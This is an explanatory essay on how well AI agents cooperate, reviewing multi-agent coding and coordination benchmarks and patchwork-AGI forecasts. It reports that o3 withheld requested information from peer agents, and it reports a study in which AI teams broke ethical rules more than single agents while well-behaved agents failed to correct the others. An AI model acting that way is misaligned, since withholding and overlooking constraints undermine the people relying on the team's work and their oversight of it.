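Researchers in the Cooperative AI programme treat cooperation as a capacity they can build and measure. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out the programme in a long paper in 2020 and in a 2021 article for *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They observed that many of AI's best-known successes were in games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas in most of life people can gain together. They divided cooperation into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments that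 others can rely on, and creating institutions such as rules and markets.

### Inherited culture and identical copies

One reply to the argument about groups is that language models have already inherited human culture. Children need social skills to absorb what their society knows, but a model gets much of it by training on text. Evans and colleagues describe language models as the accumulation of human knowledge made "computationally active". This rebuts the claim that a machine must grow up in a society to become knowledgeable. It works less well for unwritten knowledge, and it doesn't cover what happens after training. A culture keeps growing because people add to it and pass on the additions. Agents would have to do the same with what they discover at work.

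The other reply is that a single model can form a group by itself. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that makes copies of itself, gives each copy part of a problem and combines the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists some advantages such a group would have over a human organisation. Its members could exchange information very quickly, one coordinator could deal with all of them directly, and copies of one model would be less likely to pursue conflicting goals.

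Copies of an AI agent are better suited to dividing work than to correcting it. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three are copies that make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and adding more such copies won't improve it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws a similar distinction for human organisations, which gain partly from working in parallel and partly from having members with different specialities. Developers can make copies differ by giving them different instructions or information, though this may not remove errors that come from their shared training.

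It is also an open question whether copies cooperate well just because they are copies. Experiments on AI teams usually use the same model for every member, so they test this directly.

### Pairs of programmers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two new features to the same software. The features are compatible but tend to need changes in the same places. In one condition, a single agent builds both features. In the other, two agents build one each, in separate copies of the code, and can message each other. The pair succeeds only if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

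GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half as often as when one agent did everything. The pairs spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which made their edits less likely to conflict but didn't make the pairs significantly more successful. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values the code should use.

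The researchers read 50 failures closely and sorted them by cause. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan and the other acted as though it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance when a question went unanswered. These causes match the first three of Dafoe's components: understanding, commitment and communication.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Part of this drop may have happened because more features had to pass. If each extra agent added one feature, and every feature had the same independent chance of passing, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four, without any coordination problems. The actual drop was steeper, so coordination probably did get harder.

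Since January, researchers have repeated the comparison with newer models and have also tried giving the pair some organisation:

| Model | One agent | Two agents, little structure | Two agents, organised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The GPT-5.5 results come from a May follow-up by CooperBench (2026). The loosely organised pairs could now fetch each other's code, and they came close to matching a single agent. In about a third of cases, however, both agents ended up with identical code, often because they had copied one feature and lost the other. The organised pairs had a shared task list, a shared notepad and a leader that combined the two halves. On a sample of tasks, removing the notepad cut successes from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46. The typical organised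 pair was also slower than a single agent, taking 4 minutes 23 seconds rather than 3 minutes 50, because the leader kept working after its partner had finished.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Opus 4.6 results. The organised pairs beat the single agent by only two tasks out of 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Du, Zhang and colleagues also judged 183 of the original 652 tasks to be broken, so all the success rates above are probably too low. The comparisons between one agent and two are less affected, because both faced the same broken tasks.

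Two copies of a model don't automatically work well together on one job, but a little organisation removes most or all of the resulting loss in performance. The evidence that a pair does better than one agent is weaker. Two agents use more computing power, so a fair test would let the single agent use as much as the pair, perhaps to check its work.

*CoCoBench* (2026) finds a milder version of the same problem in simulated physical tasks. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but strong models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady while weaker ones declined much more. This is some evidence that coordination improves with general ability.

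### Ability without cooperation

Other experiments suggest that a model can be more capable without being more cooperative. Yadav, Black and Sourbut made cooperation as easy as they could in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). Ten agents, all copies of one model, each hold some of 100 pieces of information and have tasks that each require four particular pieces. Agents can see who holds what, ask for it and send copies at no cost. Their instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is ready, which completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

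Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 rose to 95%, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information, even though it gained nothing from this.

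That conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. In ordinary play it answered about 95% of requests, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. An uncooperative model would have ignored requests in both conditions, so o3-mini may have received more automatic requests than it could handle. The finding that capability doesn't predict cooperation is also tentative. With only eight models, the measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

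These models are all from 2025, but large differences remain among newer ones. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports trials in which agents had a shared store of notes and no instruction to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.4 each coordinated in 50 trials out of 50, while Google's Pro model never did. Success depended mostly on whether the agents wrote anything in the store for others to read. So a forecaster can't infer from a model's score on a reasoning test that copies of it will work well together, though a simple instruction may be enough to make them do so. In Yadav's experiment, spelling out the best policy roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

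### Ten thousand agents at once

Suppose a company sets 10,000 agents to work on a hard mathematical problem and has a proof within four days. Between them, the agents have put in more than a century of continuous work, but they may not have cooperated at all. If each agent works alone and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. Making many independent attempts works well in mathematics because a computer can pick out the correct proof, but it works badly for a business plan because someone would have to read all 10,000.

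Agents cooperate when one uses what another has done, for instance by building on its partial result or finding the error in it. This can achieve things that separate attempts can't, but it requires communication, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs. A group that large needs a structure in which most members don't have to deal with each other. To measure how much cooperation contributed to a result like this one, researchers could run the same number of agents for the same time without letting them communicate.

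Du and colleagues found some evidence, on a smaller scale, that organisation matters more than the number of agents. They gave software projects to a single agent, to an eight-member team with ordinary peer review, and to a team whose members could also propose and adopt binding rules. The single agent completed 8% of the groups of related requirements, the ordinary team 16% and the team with rules 20%. The ordinary team processed 13 times as much text as the single agent, while the team with rules processed only about twice as much as the single agent. In one project, the ordinary team accepted 168 changes from its members but merged only two batches of them into the finished product. The team with rules accepted fewer changes but merged 76 batches.

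They also tested whether the rules would remain useful without the team that made them. New agents with no memory of the earlier work passed 25% of tests without the rules, 35% when they could read them, and 41% when software also enforced them. The models' weights never changed. This is a small example of the cultural hypothesis, in which newcomers do better because of what others learned before them. It also suggests that a company might partly make up for its agents' inability to learn on the job and keep improving, much as a firm keeps its procedures when employees leave.

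### How teams behave

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents in simulated consultancies and software companies. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well. Agents working on one small part of a job tended to overlook constraints on the whole job, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't. People in groups often fail to correct each other too, and they rely on auditors and referees to catch what colleagues let pass. Neither difference between teams and single agents would have shown up in a test of one agent.

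### Dating a group

If it takes a group of agents to match a human organisation, when that happens depends on how well the agents coordinate as well as on the model. Suppose a project passes from one agent to another 20 times, and a mistake at any handover ruins it. If each handover works 95% of the time, the project succeeds 36% of the time. If better software raises that 95% to 99%, the project succeeds 82% of the time with the same model. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) similarly finds, in a mathematical model, that better coordination alone can tip a population of agents into organised work. Tests of individual agents would not show that such a change was coming.

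Cooperation between agents could make AGI arrive earlier than forecasts based on single agents suggest. Tomašev and colleagues describe a possibility they call "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses them, and a coordinator writes the report. A single agent with the right tools can now do all of this, so the example is no longer convincing. The idea is more plausible for work that needs many specialists, or more information than one model can take in.

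Poor coordination between agents could also delay AGI. Even if a single agent can match people on every task in an office by 2030, a group of agents might still be unable to run the office because they lose information at handovers or fail to correct each other's mistakes. This wouldn't matter under a definition of AGI about individual minds, but it could matter a great deal under OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work, since much of that work happens in organisations.

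Tomašev and colleagues add that the timing of patchwork AGI depends on how cheaply businesses can connect agents to one another and to existing work. It might arrive suddenly, with a better system for assigning tasks, or so gradually that there is no clear moment when it arrives. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. A forecaster predicting when such a network will exist would need to specify how much computing power it may use and how much help it may get from people. A network that hires people for a few narrow jobs might still count, but if people set its goals and settle its disputes, they are doing some of the coordination.
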